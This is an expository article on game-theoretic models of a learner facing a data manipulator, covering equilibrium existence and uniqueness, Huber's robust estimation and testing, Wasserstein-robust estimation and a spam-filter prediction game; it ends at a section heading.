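# Nash equilibrium between a learner and a data manipulator

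## The game, the kinds of equilibrium and the meaning of a budget

Many sources of data have a stake in the result, though standard methods in statistics and machine learning treat them as if they had none. Spam senders reword their messages once a filter catches the old ones, loan applicants work on whatever a bank's formula rewards, and a person who can add records to a training set can add misleading ones. Game theory treats the two sides as players. A learner chooses a model, a decision rule or a learning algorithm to keep prediction error low, and a manipulator alters the data for its own ends. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Researchers want to know whether a given game has an equilibrium, whether it is unique, and how it changes as the manipulator's budget (the limit on its tampering) grows.

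### Players, costs and knowledge

The learner chooses x from a set X, and the manipulator chooses y from a set Y. The learner has a loss L(x, y) and the manipulator a loss M(x, y), and each tries to minimize its own. If M = −L, the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Any other game is general-sum. Most real manipulators play general-sum games. For example, a spam sender wants one message opened and doesn't care how well the filter sorts other people's mail.

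A general-sum game with a single number per player already shows most of what can happen. Some quantity has a true average μ. The manipulator shifts the average to μ + s, and the learner, who has to predict it, picks a number θ. Their costs are

learner: (θ − μ − s)²/2

manipulator: s²/(2κ) − θs

The learner's loss is its squared error. The manipulator incurs a penalty for the size of its shift s but gains θ, the learner's number, for every unit of it, so a higher θ gives it more incentive to shift upwards. The manipulator's best response to a given θ is s = κθ, where the constant κ measures how strongly it responds to that incentive. A high κ means that the penalty for shifting is low.

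The learner's cost depends on the stage at which the data are manipulated. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a review of these games, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) distinguish poisoning, which alters the training data, from evasion, which leaves the training data unchanged and alters the inputs to the finished model. In their example of evasion, the manipulator adds one word that is common in legitimate mail to each spam message, which raises the share of spam that a simple probabilistic filter misses from 0.19 to 0.50. The learner's cost in the θ and s game likewise counts error on the shifted data. If the manipulator had shifted only the training data, a learner who fitted the shifted average would be off by s on the original population, and its cost would be s²/2 instead of zero.

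Games also differ in how much the players know about each other. In a white-box attack the manipulator knows everything about the model, in a black-box attack it can only send queries and see the answers, and most security cases fall between the two. Equilibrium analysis usually also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each player knows both cost functions and knows that the other knows them. Rios Insua and colleagues regard this as unrealistic in security, where manipulators conceal what they want. Their objection is fair, because in the θ and s game the learner cannot calculate the equilibrium without κ, and the manipulator has no reason to disclose it.

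### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A best response is the choice that costs a player least, given what the other player does. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other:

L(x\*, y\*) ≤ L(x, y\*) for every x in X, and M(x\*, y\*) ≤ M(x\*, y) for every y in Y.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium, for any number of players, as a set of strategies in which each player maximises their own payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed.

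For the θ and s game the two best responses are θ = μ + s and s = κθ. Solving them together gives

θ = μ/(1 − κ), s = κμ/(1 − κ).

With μ = 1, the learner ends at θ = 2 when κ = 0.5 and at θ = 5 when κ = 0.8. A modest increase in responsiveness more than doubles the distortion because each player's move gives the other a reason to move further. The learner's loss is zero in both cases because it predicts the shifted average perfectly, even though the shift itself is the damage.

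Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same time, or at least without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other sees the commitment and gives its best response. A learner who leads minimises L(x, y(x)), where y(x) is the manipulator's best response to x. In the θ and s game with κ below 1, a leading learner would still pick the Nash value, because it cannot reduce its loss any further. With κ = 0.25, a leading manipulator would shift by 1/2 instead of the Nash value of 1/3, because it can count on the learner to follow.

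So far each player has made a single choice, called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over these choices, and a player who uses one tries to minimize expected cost.

### Three forms of budget

A share budget lets the manipulator replace a fraction α of the data with anything it likes (a cap on the number of points works the same way). *Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) gives a small example. Two classes have different averages on some attribute, and the manipulator replaces a share α of each class with points centred midway between the two averages. Both averages move towards the middle, and the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − α. If the averages are 0 and 10 and α is 0.1, they become 0.5 and 9.5. A learner who selects attributes by how well they separate the classes may then drop a good one.

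A radius budget lets the manipulator change every input, but none by more than a distance ε. A cost budget sets no limit but penalises movement, as the term s²/(2κ) does.

Share and radius budgets shrink the manipulator's action set, while a cost budget leaves the set unchanged and alters the manipulator's payoff. This difference changes the equilibrium even in the smallest example, the θ and s game. If the cost term is removed and s must instead lie between −ε and ε, the manipulator shifts as far as it can in the direction of θ's sign, and for positive μ there is an equilibrium at θ = μ + ε. The distortion there equals the radius, so it stays finite, whereas under the cost budget it grows without bound as κ approaches 1. However, once ε exceeds μ, the radius budget produces two more equilibria, at θ = 0 and at θ = μ − ε.

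### When a pure equilibrium exists

The main existence theorem for pure strategies is named after Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* states that a game has a pure Nash equilibrium if every action set is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space and every payoff is continuous in all the choices and quasiconcave in the player's own. Compact here means closed and bounded, and a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. For a player who minimises a cost, quasiconcavity means that the player's choices keeping the cost at or below any given level form a convex set, which is true of every convex cost.

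Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, proves the theorem for concave payoffs, and in the proof each condition has a job:

1. A continuous cost reaches its minimum on a compact set, so each player has at least one best response to anything the other does.
2. With convex costs, any point between two cheapest choices is itself a cheapest choice, so the best responses form a convex set.
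3. By continuity, best responses survive limits. If the manipulator's choices converge to y, and the learner's best responses to them converge to x, then x is a best response to y.
4. Together the two best-response rules send every pair of choices to a convex set of pairs. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to any rule with these properties on a compact convex set, and it yields a pair that belongs to its own image. Each half of that pair is a best response to the other half.

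The θ and s game shows that an equilibrium may not exist without compactness. When κ = 1, μ = 1, and θ and s can be any real numbers, an equilibrium would need both θ = 1 + s and s = θ, which is impossible. If the players take turns responding to each other, both numbers keep growing. If θ is confined to the interval from −10 to 10, and s to an interval wide enough not to bind, the theorem applies again and the equilibrium is θ = s = 10.

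Continuity can fail just as easily, for example when a filter blocks every message whose score reaches a threshold and a sender wants the highest score that still gets through. For any score below the threshold, a slightly higher one also passes, so the sender has no best response.

### Why a player may need to mix

Convexity fails when a player must pick from a list, so even a finite game may have no pure equilibrium. Farchi and colleagues built their main model around such a case, in which a social security office learns from past records who is eligible for support. Taxable income and home ownership are typically correlated, so the office can learn from either. An intermediary that earns a fee for each successful claim wants to corrupt whichever attribute the office uses.

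In the model, the attributes fall into groups of near-duplicates, B₁ to B_k. The learner picks one attribute from each group to learn from, and the manipulator picks one from each group to corrupt. The learner loses 1 for every match and the manipulator gains 1, so the game is zero-sum. In any group of two or more attributes, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always gain by switching. At equilibrium, both players pick from each group at random with equal probabilities, and the expected number of matches is the sum of 1/|Bᵢ| over the groups, where |Bᵢ| is the number of attributes in group i. For example, data of the form x, 2x, y, 2y has two groups of two, so the expected number of matches is one.

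The model allows one corrupted copy per group, but it extends easily to a manipulator who can corrupt b of each group's m copies.

- If the learner picks each copy with probability 1/m, any b corrupted copies catch it with probability b/m.
- If the manipulator picks its b copies at random, each copy is corrupt with probability b/m, so the learner fares the same whichever copy it uses.

Neither can do better alone, and the chance of a hit at equilibrium is b/m.

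The defence depends on the duplicates being interchangeable, and Farchi and colleagues tested this on small greyscale pictures of clothing. A standard classifier trained on 800 images with all 784 pixels reached an accuracy of 0.786 ± 0.030. With one random pixel from each of 250 to 300 groups it reached 0.77, and results became comparable to those from the full images at about 200 groups. At 200 groups, each group has roughly four pixels, so a manipulator who corrupts one pixel per group still corrupts about a quarter of the pixels the learner uses. The experiment included no manipulator, so it did not measure how much this corruption would reduce accuracy.

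Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In his proof, he defines an adjustment in which each player adds weight to any pure strategy that would do better than their current mixture. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination of the players' mixtures unchanged, and at that combination no player can improve by switching to a pure strategy.

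Manipulators often choose from a continuum of actions rather than a finite set. Glicksberg (1952) shows in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* that a mixed equilibrium still exists if the pure action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. No convexity condition is needed because expected cost is linear in a player's own probabilities, so a blend of two best mixtures is also a best mixture. The space of mixtures has infinitely many dimensions, so Glicksberg first had to extend Kakutani's theorem beyond Euclidean space.

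### The value of a zero-sum game

A zero-sum game needs only one function L, which the learner minimises and the manipulator maximises. Suppose the players of the attribute game may use only pure strategies and b is smaller than m. The player who moves second then always gets the outcome it wants. The learner is certain to be hit if it has to reveal its choice first, and certain to escape if the manipulator has to reveal first.

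Mixing closes this gap. Glicksberg derives the minimax theorem for continuous payoffs on compact sets directly from the existence of an equilibrium:

min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y),

where x and y now stand for mixed strategies and L for expected loss. The common number is the value of the game. The equality also goes by the name of strong duality, a term borrowed from optimisation theory, where it means that a problem and its dual have the same optimal value. A learner who announces its probabilities in advance, while keeping the actual draw secret, loses nothing by the announcement. A year before *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash, in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, had observed that for two-person zero-sum games the minimax theorem and the existence of an equilibrium are equivalent.

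If L is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the manipulator's, and both sets are convex and compact, the same equality holds in pure strategies, so neither player needs to randomise.

### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

Existence theorems leave open how many equilibria there are. The standard tool for that question is due to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Collect each player's cost gradient in its own choice into one vector, the pseudo-gradient F. It is strictly monotone if, for any two distinct pairs of choices z and z′,

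(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) > 0.

A game with convex action sets and a strictly monotone pseudo-gradient has at most one equilibrium. Sakos proves this under a slightly stronger condition, and the same argument works here. If z and z′ are both equilibria, no player can lower its cost by moving from z towards z′, so F(z) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0. For the same reason, F(z′) · (z − z′) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity unless z = z′.

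For the θ and s game, F = (θ − μ − s, s/κ − θ). Let Δθ and Δs be the differences between two pairs of choices. The product in the condition is then

(Δθ − Δs)² + (1/κ − 1)(Δs)²,

which is positive for every nonzero difference exactly when κ is below 1. The general form of the condition lets one weight the two gradients by different positive constants, but here no choice of weights extends the range.

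Each player's own cost in this game is strictly convex for every positive κ, but that alone does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Rosen's condition for uniqueness compares the curvature of each player's cost in its own choice with how strongly each player's choice affects the other's gradient. The condition holds for κ below 1 and fails above 1, where the effect between players is stronger. When it holds, Rosen also shows that play converges to the equilibrium from any start if each player keeps adjusting its choice along its own gradient in continuous time.

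With μ = 1 the equilibria are as follows.

| κ | Rosen's condition | θ at equilibrium, no bounds | θ at equilibrium, θ confined to [−10, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | holds | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | holds | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | fails | none | 10 |
| 1.05 | fails | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | fails | −1 | −10, −1 and 10 |

In the row for κ = 1.05, the uniqueness condition fails but the equilibrium is still unique. For −10 to be an equilibrium, the learner's preferred reply to s = −10κ, which is 1 − 10κ, must be at or below −10, and this happens only when κ is at least 1.1. Between 1 and 1.1, the equilibrium therefore remains unique even though the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure shows only that this particular proof does not apply.

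In a zero-sum game, the two players' effects on each other cancel in the product, so a loss that is convex for the learner and concave for the manipulator always gives a pseudo-gradient whose product is at least zero. Sakos works this out for rock-paper-scissors with mixed strategies, where the product is zero everywhere, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. Adding a small quadratic penalty on each player's strategy makes it strictly monotone, and the analysis of spam filters relies on penalties of this kind.

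### What several equilibria mean for the players

In a zero-sum game, having several equilibria does little harm. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. Each step below uses the fact that one of the four choices is a best response:

L(x₁, y₁) ≤ L(x₂, y₁) ≤ L(x₂, y₂) ≤ L(x₁, y₂) ≤ L(x₁, y₁).

The chain ends where it began, so all the terms are equal. The loss is therefore the same at both equilibria, and the crossed pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are also equilibria. Nash called this property interchangeability. The attribute game with four copies, of which the manipulator can corrupt two, has many equilibria. For example, the manipulator may pick one of the six pairs of copies at random, or toss a coin to decide whether to corrupt copies 1 and 2 or copies 3 and 4. Either way, each copy is corrupt half the time, and the learner can mix evenly without knowing which method the manipulator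 uses.

In general-sum games, by contrast, players can do badly if they aim for different equilibria. In one of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two strategies, and both receive 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but if the players aim for different ones, each gets −10. Similarly, in the θ and s game at κ = 2, (10, 20) and (−10, −20) are both equilibria. The learner's loss is 60.5 at the first and 40.5 at the second, but 420.5 if it plays 10 while the manipulator plays −20. A learner in such a game has to know which equilibrium the manipulator expects, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not specify this.

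### What happens as the manipulator's set grows

In a zero-sum game, a larger budget cannot leave the manipulator worse off at equilibrium. Let V(Y) be the value when the manipulator chooses from Y, and let Y′ contain Y.

For every x, the maximum of L(x, y) over Y′ is at least the maximum over Y.

Taking the minimum over x on both sides gives V(Y′) ≥ V(Y).

A larger share or radius gives the manipulator a larger set of choices, so neither can lower the learner's loss at equilibrium. If the manipulator incurs a penalty for tampering and the game is still zero-sum, a smaller penalty raises its payoff at every pair of choices, and the same argument applies. This argument shows the direction of the effect but not its rate. In the attribute game, the value rises by 1/m with each additional copy the manipulator can corrupt, until b = m and it can corrupt all m copies.

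The proof uses a single loss function throughout, and its conclusion is false for general-sum games. Handina and Mazumdar (2024) show this from the learner's side in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*. They consider games that satisfy some smoothness conditions and have a strongly monotone pseudo-gradient, which makes the equilibrium unique. If some other pair of choices would lower the learner's loss without raising the other player's, the learner can remove part of its own action set and reach an equilibrium with a strictly lower loss. The theorem guarantees that such a restriction exists, but finding it requires knowledge of the other player's loss function that a learner may not have.

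Restricting the manipulator's choices can also help it. In the θ and s game with μ = 1, κ = 0.25 and s between 0 and 10, the manipulator shifts by 1/3 at equilibrium and gains 2/9, or about 0.22. If shifts smaller than 1/2 are forbidden, it shifts by exactly 1/2, the learner responds with θ = 1.5, and the manipulator's gain rises to 0.25. The ban has the same effect as letting the manipulator move first, because the learner can no longer expect a smaller shift.

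## Estimating a mean when a share of the data is replaced

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber posed and solved a zero-sum game in which the manipulator's budget is a share of the data. The learner estimates the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 from n independent observations. Each observation comes from that distribution with probability 1 − α and, with probability α, from one that the manipulator chooses. The manipulator may choose any distribution that is symmetric about the true centre. Huber's manipulator represents worst-case conditions in nature rather than a person with a motive, but the mathematics is the same.

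With the true centre at zero, the observations have density f = (1 − α)φ + αh, where φ is the standard normal density and h is the manipulator's symmetric density. The standard normal cumulative distribution is Φ.

The learner picks a function ρ and reports the number T that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over the observations. Statisticians call this rule an M-estimator. Taking ρ(t) = t²/2 gives the sample mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. The slope of ρ, written ψ, measures how strongly an observation pulls on the estimate. This pull grows with the observation's distance from T for the mean but is equally strong at any distance for the median.

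The payoff is the asymptotic variance V, which is n times the variance of the estimate in large samples. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the formula for symmetric f, with E for the average under f:

V(ψ, f) = E[ψ(x)²] / (E[ψ′(x)])²

For the sample mean, V equals (1 − α) plus α times the variance of h, and that variance has no upper limit. If 1% of the observations are at ±100, V is about 101 instead of 1. Capping the pull ψ at a constant keeps V finite whatever h the manipulator picks, so the learner has to choose the cap.

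### The least favourable distribution

Suppose first that the learner knows f. Its best M-estimator is maximum likelihood, which has ψ = −f′/f and V = 1/I(f), where I(f) is the Fisher information, the integral of f′(x)²/f(x). No other ψ gives a smaller V, because integration by parts gives E[ψ′] = E[ψ · (−f′/f)], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of the right-hand side is at most E[ψ²] · I(f).

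A manipulator facing such a learner wants the Fisher information to be as small as possible. Huber showed that the value of the game is the reciprocal of this minimum, a result that *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) takes as its starting point. Information is high where the logarithm of the density is steep, and for a normal density the steepness at x is |x|, so the tails are the most informative part. The manipulator can add mass to (1 − α)φ but never remove any. Its best plan is to fill in the tails until the steepness nowhere exceeds some k:

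f₀(x) = (1 − α)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k

f₀(x) = (1 − α)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k

This density has a normal centre and exponential tails. It must integrate to 1, which ties k to the budget. The centre contributes (1 − α)(2Φ(k) − 1) and each tail contributes (1 − α)φ(k)/k. Setting the total to 1 and rearranging gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = α/(1 − α).

The maximum-likelihood pull for f₀ is ψ₀(x) = x between −k and k, and it stays at k above that range and at −k below it. The learner therefore gives nearby observations the same pull they have in the sample mean and caps the pull of all the others. The matching ρ, now called the Huber loss, is quadratic between −k and k and linear outside.

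The exponential tails are much lighter than Huber had expected, because very distant outliers are easy to spot. If the manipulator scattered a 5% share thinly around ±100, a learner who knew this could discard those points and keep 95% of the sample, which would give a V of about 1.05. The exponential tails raise V to 1.256, because many of the points in them could just as well be genuine.

### Why neither player can gain by switching

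The Cauchy–Schwarz argument already covers the learner, since ψ₀ attains the lowest possible V against f₀.

For the manipulator, take a learner who caps the pull at k. The numerator of V is the average squared pull, and a contaminating point can contribute at most k² to it. The denominator is the squared share of observations closer than k, because ψ₀′ is 1 there and 0 further out. A contaminating point beyond k therefore adds as much as possible to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. In f₀ all the contamination lies beyond k, so the manipulator cannot improve on it. Both E[ψ₀²] and E[ψ₀′] then equal (1 − α)(2Φ(k) − 1), and the value of the game is

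1/[(1 − α)(2Φ(k) − 1)].

Against this learner, any symmetric h that lies entirely beyond k does equally well, because a point at 1,000 does no more damage than one just past the cap. But only the exponential tails make the cap at k the learner's best response.

Huber's solution shows that this game has an equilibrium, although the existence theorems for compact sets do not cover it directly because contaminating mass can move off to infinity. The equilibrium is unique because Fisher information is convex. An equal blend of two densities has at most the average of their information, with equality only if f′/f is the same for both everywhere, which forces the densities to coincide. The manipulator's set is convex, so if two different densities shared the minimum, their blend would also be in the set and have even less information. The minimizing density f₀ is therefore unique, and it determines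 ψ₀ up to a constant factor, which does not affect the estimate.

The same reasoning applies to other convex sets of distributions that contain one with least information. Loh describes a budget under which the cumulative distribution may differ from Φ by at most a fixed small amount at any point. The manipulator can then remove mass from the centre, which a budget on the share of data replaced does not allow. The least favourable density follows a squared cosine near zero and the normal curve farther out, and has exponential tails.

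### How the equilibrium moves with the share

The table gives the equilibrium cap and the value for several shares. The last two columns give the median's V under its worst contamination, π/[2(1 − α)²], and the capped estimator's V on clean data, calculated from a formula in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026).

| α | Cap k | Value of the game | Median, worst case | Capped estimator, clean data |
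|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 1 | 1.571 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 1.065 | 1.603 | 1.012 |
| 0.05 | 1.399 | 1.256 | 1.740 | 1.047 |
| 0.10 | 1.140 | 1.490 | 1.939 | 1.081 |
| 0.20 | 0.862 | 2.046 | 2.454 | 1.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.436 | 5.928 | 6.283 | 1.292 |

The caps and values come from Huber's 1964 table. Solving the equation again gives the same numbers, except that it gives k = 1.398 for α = 0.05.

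As α falls to zero, the cap goes to infinity and the estimator becomes the sample mean. As α approaches 1, the cap shrinks to zero, the estimator becomes the median, and the game's value grows without bound. If the data turn out to be clean, the estimator's variance exceeds the sample mean's by at most about 57%, the figure for the median.

The value rises unevenly with contamination. The first percentage point adds 0.065, while each point between 1% and 10% adds about 0.047 on average. A learner who expects almost no contamination sets a high cap, so the few bad data points can each shift the estimate a lot. Beyond 20%, the value rises much more steeply.

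The learner has to know α to choose the equilibrium cap, and in practice it rarely does. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) points out that the estimator's large-sample distribution depends on both α and h, which are unknown, and that analysts commonly proceed as if the data were clean. They usually set k = 1.345, which gives 95% of the mean's efficiency on normal data. By Huber's equation, this is the equilibrium cap for an α of about 5.8%. If α is actually 20%, the worst V under that cap is 2.15, against 2.05 at equilibrium, so a bad guess about α raises the worst V only slightly here. The theory also assumes that the standard deviation of the clean data is known, and an analyst who has to estimate it needs a robust method for that too.

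### Contamination on one side

The symmetry assumption keeps every estimator in this game centred on the true mean, so only variance matters. Without this assumption, a manipulator can put all its points on one side and create bias that does not shrink as the sample grows.

The sample mean then shifts by α times the mean of h, which can be any number. The median shifts furthest when all the contamination lies on one side, and its worst bias b solves (1 − α)Φ(b) = 1/2. The value of b is 0.013 at α = 0.01, 0.066 at 0.05, 0.140 at 0.10 and 0.319 at 0.20. With 5% contamination, this bias equals the median's standard error at about 400 observations and exceeds it in larger samples.

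Loh shows that no translation-invariant estimator has a smaller worst bias than the median. (Translation-invariant means that if every observation moves by some amount, the estimate moves by the same amount.) The proof uses two distributions:

1. Let F₊ have density (1 − α)φ(x) up to b and (1 − α)φ(x − 2b) beyond it. It is symmetric about b, integrates to 1 and nowhere falls below (1 − α)φ, so the manipulator can produce it.
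2. Its mirror image F₋ is symmetric about −b. It has the same shape as F₊, moved 2b to the left.
3. A translation-invariant estimator must therefore settle on numbers exactly 2b apart in the two cases. The true centre is zero in both, so in at least one of them the error is b or more.

If the payoff is the size of the bias, this game has no pure equilibrium. A learner who knew the manipulator had chosen F₊ would subtract b and have no bias. The manipulator must therefore choose between F₊ and F₋ with equal probability, and the median is a best response to that. The learner's equilibrium choice does not depend on α, whereas in the symmetric game it changed with every increase in the budget.

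The value b becomes infinite at α = 1/2, because the data may then consist of two equal normal clusters as far apart as the manipulator likes, and the learner cannot tell which is genuine. Statisticians describe this limit by the breakdown point, the largest share of a sample that can be replaced by arbitrary values without the estimate becoming unbounded. It is zero for the mean and just under one half for the median, the highest possible for a translation-invariant estimator. In the symmetric game the value stays finite for every α below 1, so it understates the possible error when the contamination may be lopsided.

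A learner who cares about both bias and variance has to trade them off. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, allow asymmetric contamination and look for estimators that minimise combined measures of the two, such as approximate quantiles of the estimate's distribution.

Huber's manipulator also has to choose h before the sample exists. A stronger one looks at the sample first, then replaces a share α of it. According to Loh, at a fixed confidence level, no estimator of a normal mean can guarantee an error of smaller order than α + 1/√n against this manipulator, and the median achieves that order. With d unknown means, taking the median of each coordinate gives an error that grows like α√d. Tukey's more elaborate median avoids this growth, but computing it takes time of order n^(d−1), so researchers have turned to faster methods such as filtering out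 suspicious points.

### Testing between two contaminated hypotheses

*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) extended the approach to a learner who must decide which of two distributions, P₀ or P₁, produced the data. The classical test multiplies the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all observations and compares the product with a threshold. A single observation with a ratio near zero or infinity can determine the result regardless of the others. Huber's test therefore raises any ratio below a lower bound c′ to c′ and lowers any ratio above an upper bound c″ to c″.

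The manipulator's strategy determines the bounds. Under P₀, it contaminates the data where the ratio is above c″, because those observations are the strongest evidence for the wrong hypothesis. Under P₁, it does so where the ratio is below the lower bound. The two resulting densities form a least favourable pair whose ratio at any x is the clipped ratio, so the learner's best test against that pair is the clipped test.

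For a test between two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, a single observation at 10 multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of mean 1 by about 13,000 without clipping. With α = 0.05 for both hypotheses, the equilibrium test clips each observation's ratio to between 0.39 and 2.59. With α = 0.20, the bounds are 0.80 and 1.26. At α ≈ 0.277 both bounds reach 1, so every observation has a ratio of 1 and the test no longer depends on the data.

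At this share the two sets of contaminated distributions begin to overlap. In general, they overlap once α reaches D/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same event. The manipulator can then produce the same distribution under either hypothesis, so the learner can do no better than guess at random, however large the sample. An equilibrium still exists but is trivial, and a larger budget does not change it. The threshold is consistent with the median's bias, which at α ≈ 0.277 is 0.5, half the distance between the two means.

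*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends the result to composite hypotheses, each of which is a family of distributions. If two such families have a least favourable pair without contamination, contaminating that pair in Huber's way yields the least favourable pair for the contaminated families. The tests also remain valid if the learner uses the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data.

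### A budget on movement

A share budget lets the manipulator put a few points anywhere. *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) instead limits how far the whole distribution can move. The learner observes y = Hx + w, where H is a known matrix, x is an unknown signal and w is independent noise. It estimates x to minimise the expected squared error. The manipulator chooses the distributions of x and w, each of which must stay within a given Wasserstein distance of a nominal distribution, the learner's best guess in advance.

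The Wasserstein distance used here is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The limits on this distance are r_x and r_w. Because they cap the average movement, a single point can move far if most others stay put, but not arbitrarily far. With a limit of 0.5, the manipulator can move 1% of the mass by at most 5.

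If the nominal distributions are normal and the nominal noise has no direction of zero variance, the game has a Nash equilibrium. The manipulator picks normal distributions, and the learner uses an affine rule, meaning a linear function of y plus a constant. The usual minimax theorem does not give this directly, because a mixture of two permitted choices can make signal and noise dependent, so the manipulator's set is not convex. Nguyen and colleagues enclose the game between two easier ones:

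- In one, the learner may use only affine rules, while the manipulator may choose any distributions whose means and covariances satisfy the distance limits. This can only raise the value.
- In the other, the manipulator may use only normal distributions with the nominal means, while the learner may use any rule. This can only lower the value.

They prove that the two values are equal, so neither player does worse by being restricted. The learner's rule is also essentially unique. By interchangeability, any other equilibrium rule must be a best response to the same normal distributions, and the only such response is the conditional mean of x given y.

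In one dimension with H = 1, the equilibrium takes two lines of algebra. For normal distributions with equal means, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between their standard deviations. If the signal has standard deviation s and the noise t, the learner gives y the weight s²/(s² + t²), and its expected squared error is s²t²/(s² + t²). This rises with both s and t, so the manipulator stretches each by its full radius. With nominal standard deviations of 1, the results are:

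| r_x (signal) | r_w (noise) | Learner's weight on y | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A larger signal budget makes the learner rely more on the observation, and a larger noise budget makes it rely more on its prior guess. In this example, if both grow together, the rule stays the same while the error quadruples. The manipulator never shifts the means at equilibrium because the learner would correct for a predictable shift, so it does better to use the distance to increase the spread.

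The least favourable distribution stays normal at every radius and only becomes wider. Unlike in Huber's game, the learner therefore never caps an observation's influence. Nguyen and colleagues extend the equilibrium to elliptical nominal distributions, some of which have heavier tails than the normal, provided that signal and noise need only be uncorrelated. Even then, the learner's rule depends only on means and covariances. For other nominal distributions, the two bounding values can differ, and the proof no longer works.

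How the manipulator's distance is measured also affects whether the learner's rule changes at all. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on a related game, without the structure y = Hx + w, in which the manipulator is limited by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on the average log-ratio of two densities. When the nominal distribution in that game is normal, the learner's equilibrium rule is the one it would use with no manipulator, whatever the budget.

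## A spam filter and spam senders with different goals

Huber's manipulator gains exactly what the learner loses. This describes email poorly because providers and senders disagree about spam, but both want honest mail delivered. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) give each side its own cost function and work out when the resulting general-sum game has exactly one equilibrium. "Static" means both players move at the same time.

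### The two cost functions

The learner starts with n old messages. Each is a vector xᵢ recording which words the message contains, with a label yᵢ of +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The learner picks a weight vector w, and its filter blocks any message x with a positive score w·x. The manipulator picks a replacement vᵢ for every xᵢ. The replacements represent the mail that senders will write in future, so this is evasion, and the learner fits its filter to the altered sample because it expects new mail to look like that. The costs are

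learner: Σ aᵢ ℓ_L(w·vᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L Ω_L(w)

manipulator: Σ bᵢ ℓ_M(w·vᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_M Ω_M(x, v)

The positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much message i matters to each player, and each set sums to 1. The losses ℓ_L and ℓ_M depend on the score. Ω_L is a regulariser, which penalises large weights to keep the filter from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Ω_M penalises changes to the messages. This limits how much the manipulator can change them, and a smaller ρ_M allows larger changes.

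The main example is Nash logistic regression. With z for the score, the losses are

on spam: log(1 + e^(−z)) for the learner, log(1 + e^z) for the manipulator

on legitimate mail: log(1 + e^z) for both

Ω_L is half the squared length of w, and Ω_M is half the squared distance between vᵢ and xᵢ, averaged over the messages.

The manipulator here represents all senders, including honest ones, and any sender loses when the filter blocks a message, so the two players' losses are identical on legitimate mail. On spam the players want opposite outcomes, but their losses don't add up to a constant. At a score of 3 the learner loses 0.05 and the manipulator 3.05, while at a score of zero both lose 0.69. Each player also has a penalty that the other doesn't share, and the weights aᵢ and bᵢ can differ. For example, a provider may care most about missing business mail, and a fraudster about the few messages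 that bring in money. A learner who treated this as a zero-sum game would be preparing for a manipulator who benefits when legitimate mail is blocked.

A simultaneous-move game is suitable when the provider keeps its filter secret. If senders can inspect the filter before they write, Brückner and colleagues recommend a Stackelberg model instead. They also assume that each player knows both cost functions, and their experiments show that this assumption is hard to satisfy.

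### At least one equilibrium

Their existence lemma has three conditions:

- Both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score.
- Both regularisers are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that their curvature in every direction stays above some positive number.
- Both action sets are nonempty, compact and convex.

The score is linear in the message for a fixed filter and linear in the filter's weights for a fixed message. A convex loss of the score is therefore convex in each player's own choice, and the standard existence theorem for pure-strategy equilibria applies. The lemma holds for every positive ρ_M, so a larger budget never removes the equilibrium.

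Treating the manipulator's set as convex is a simplification. A real message either contains a word or doesn't, but the manipulator in this game can add 0.3 of a word. Brückner and colleagues expect this extra freedom to make the filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

### The uniqueness proof, step by step

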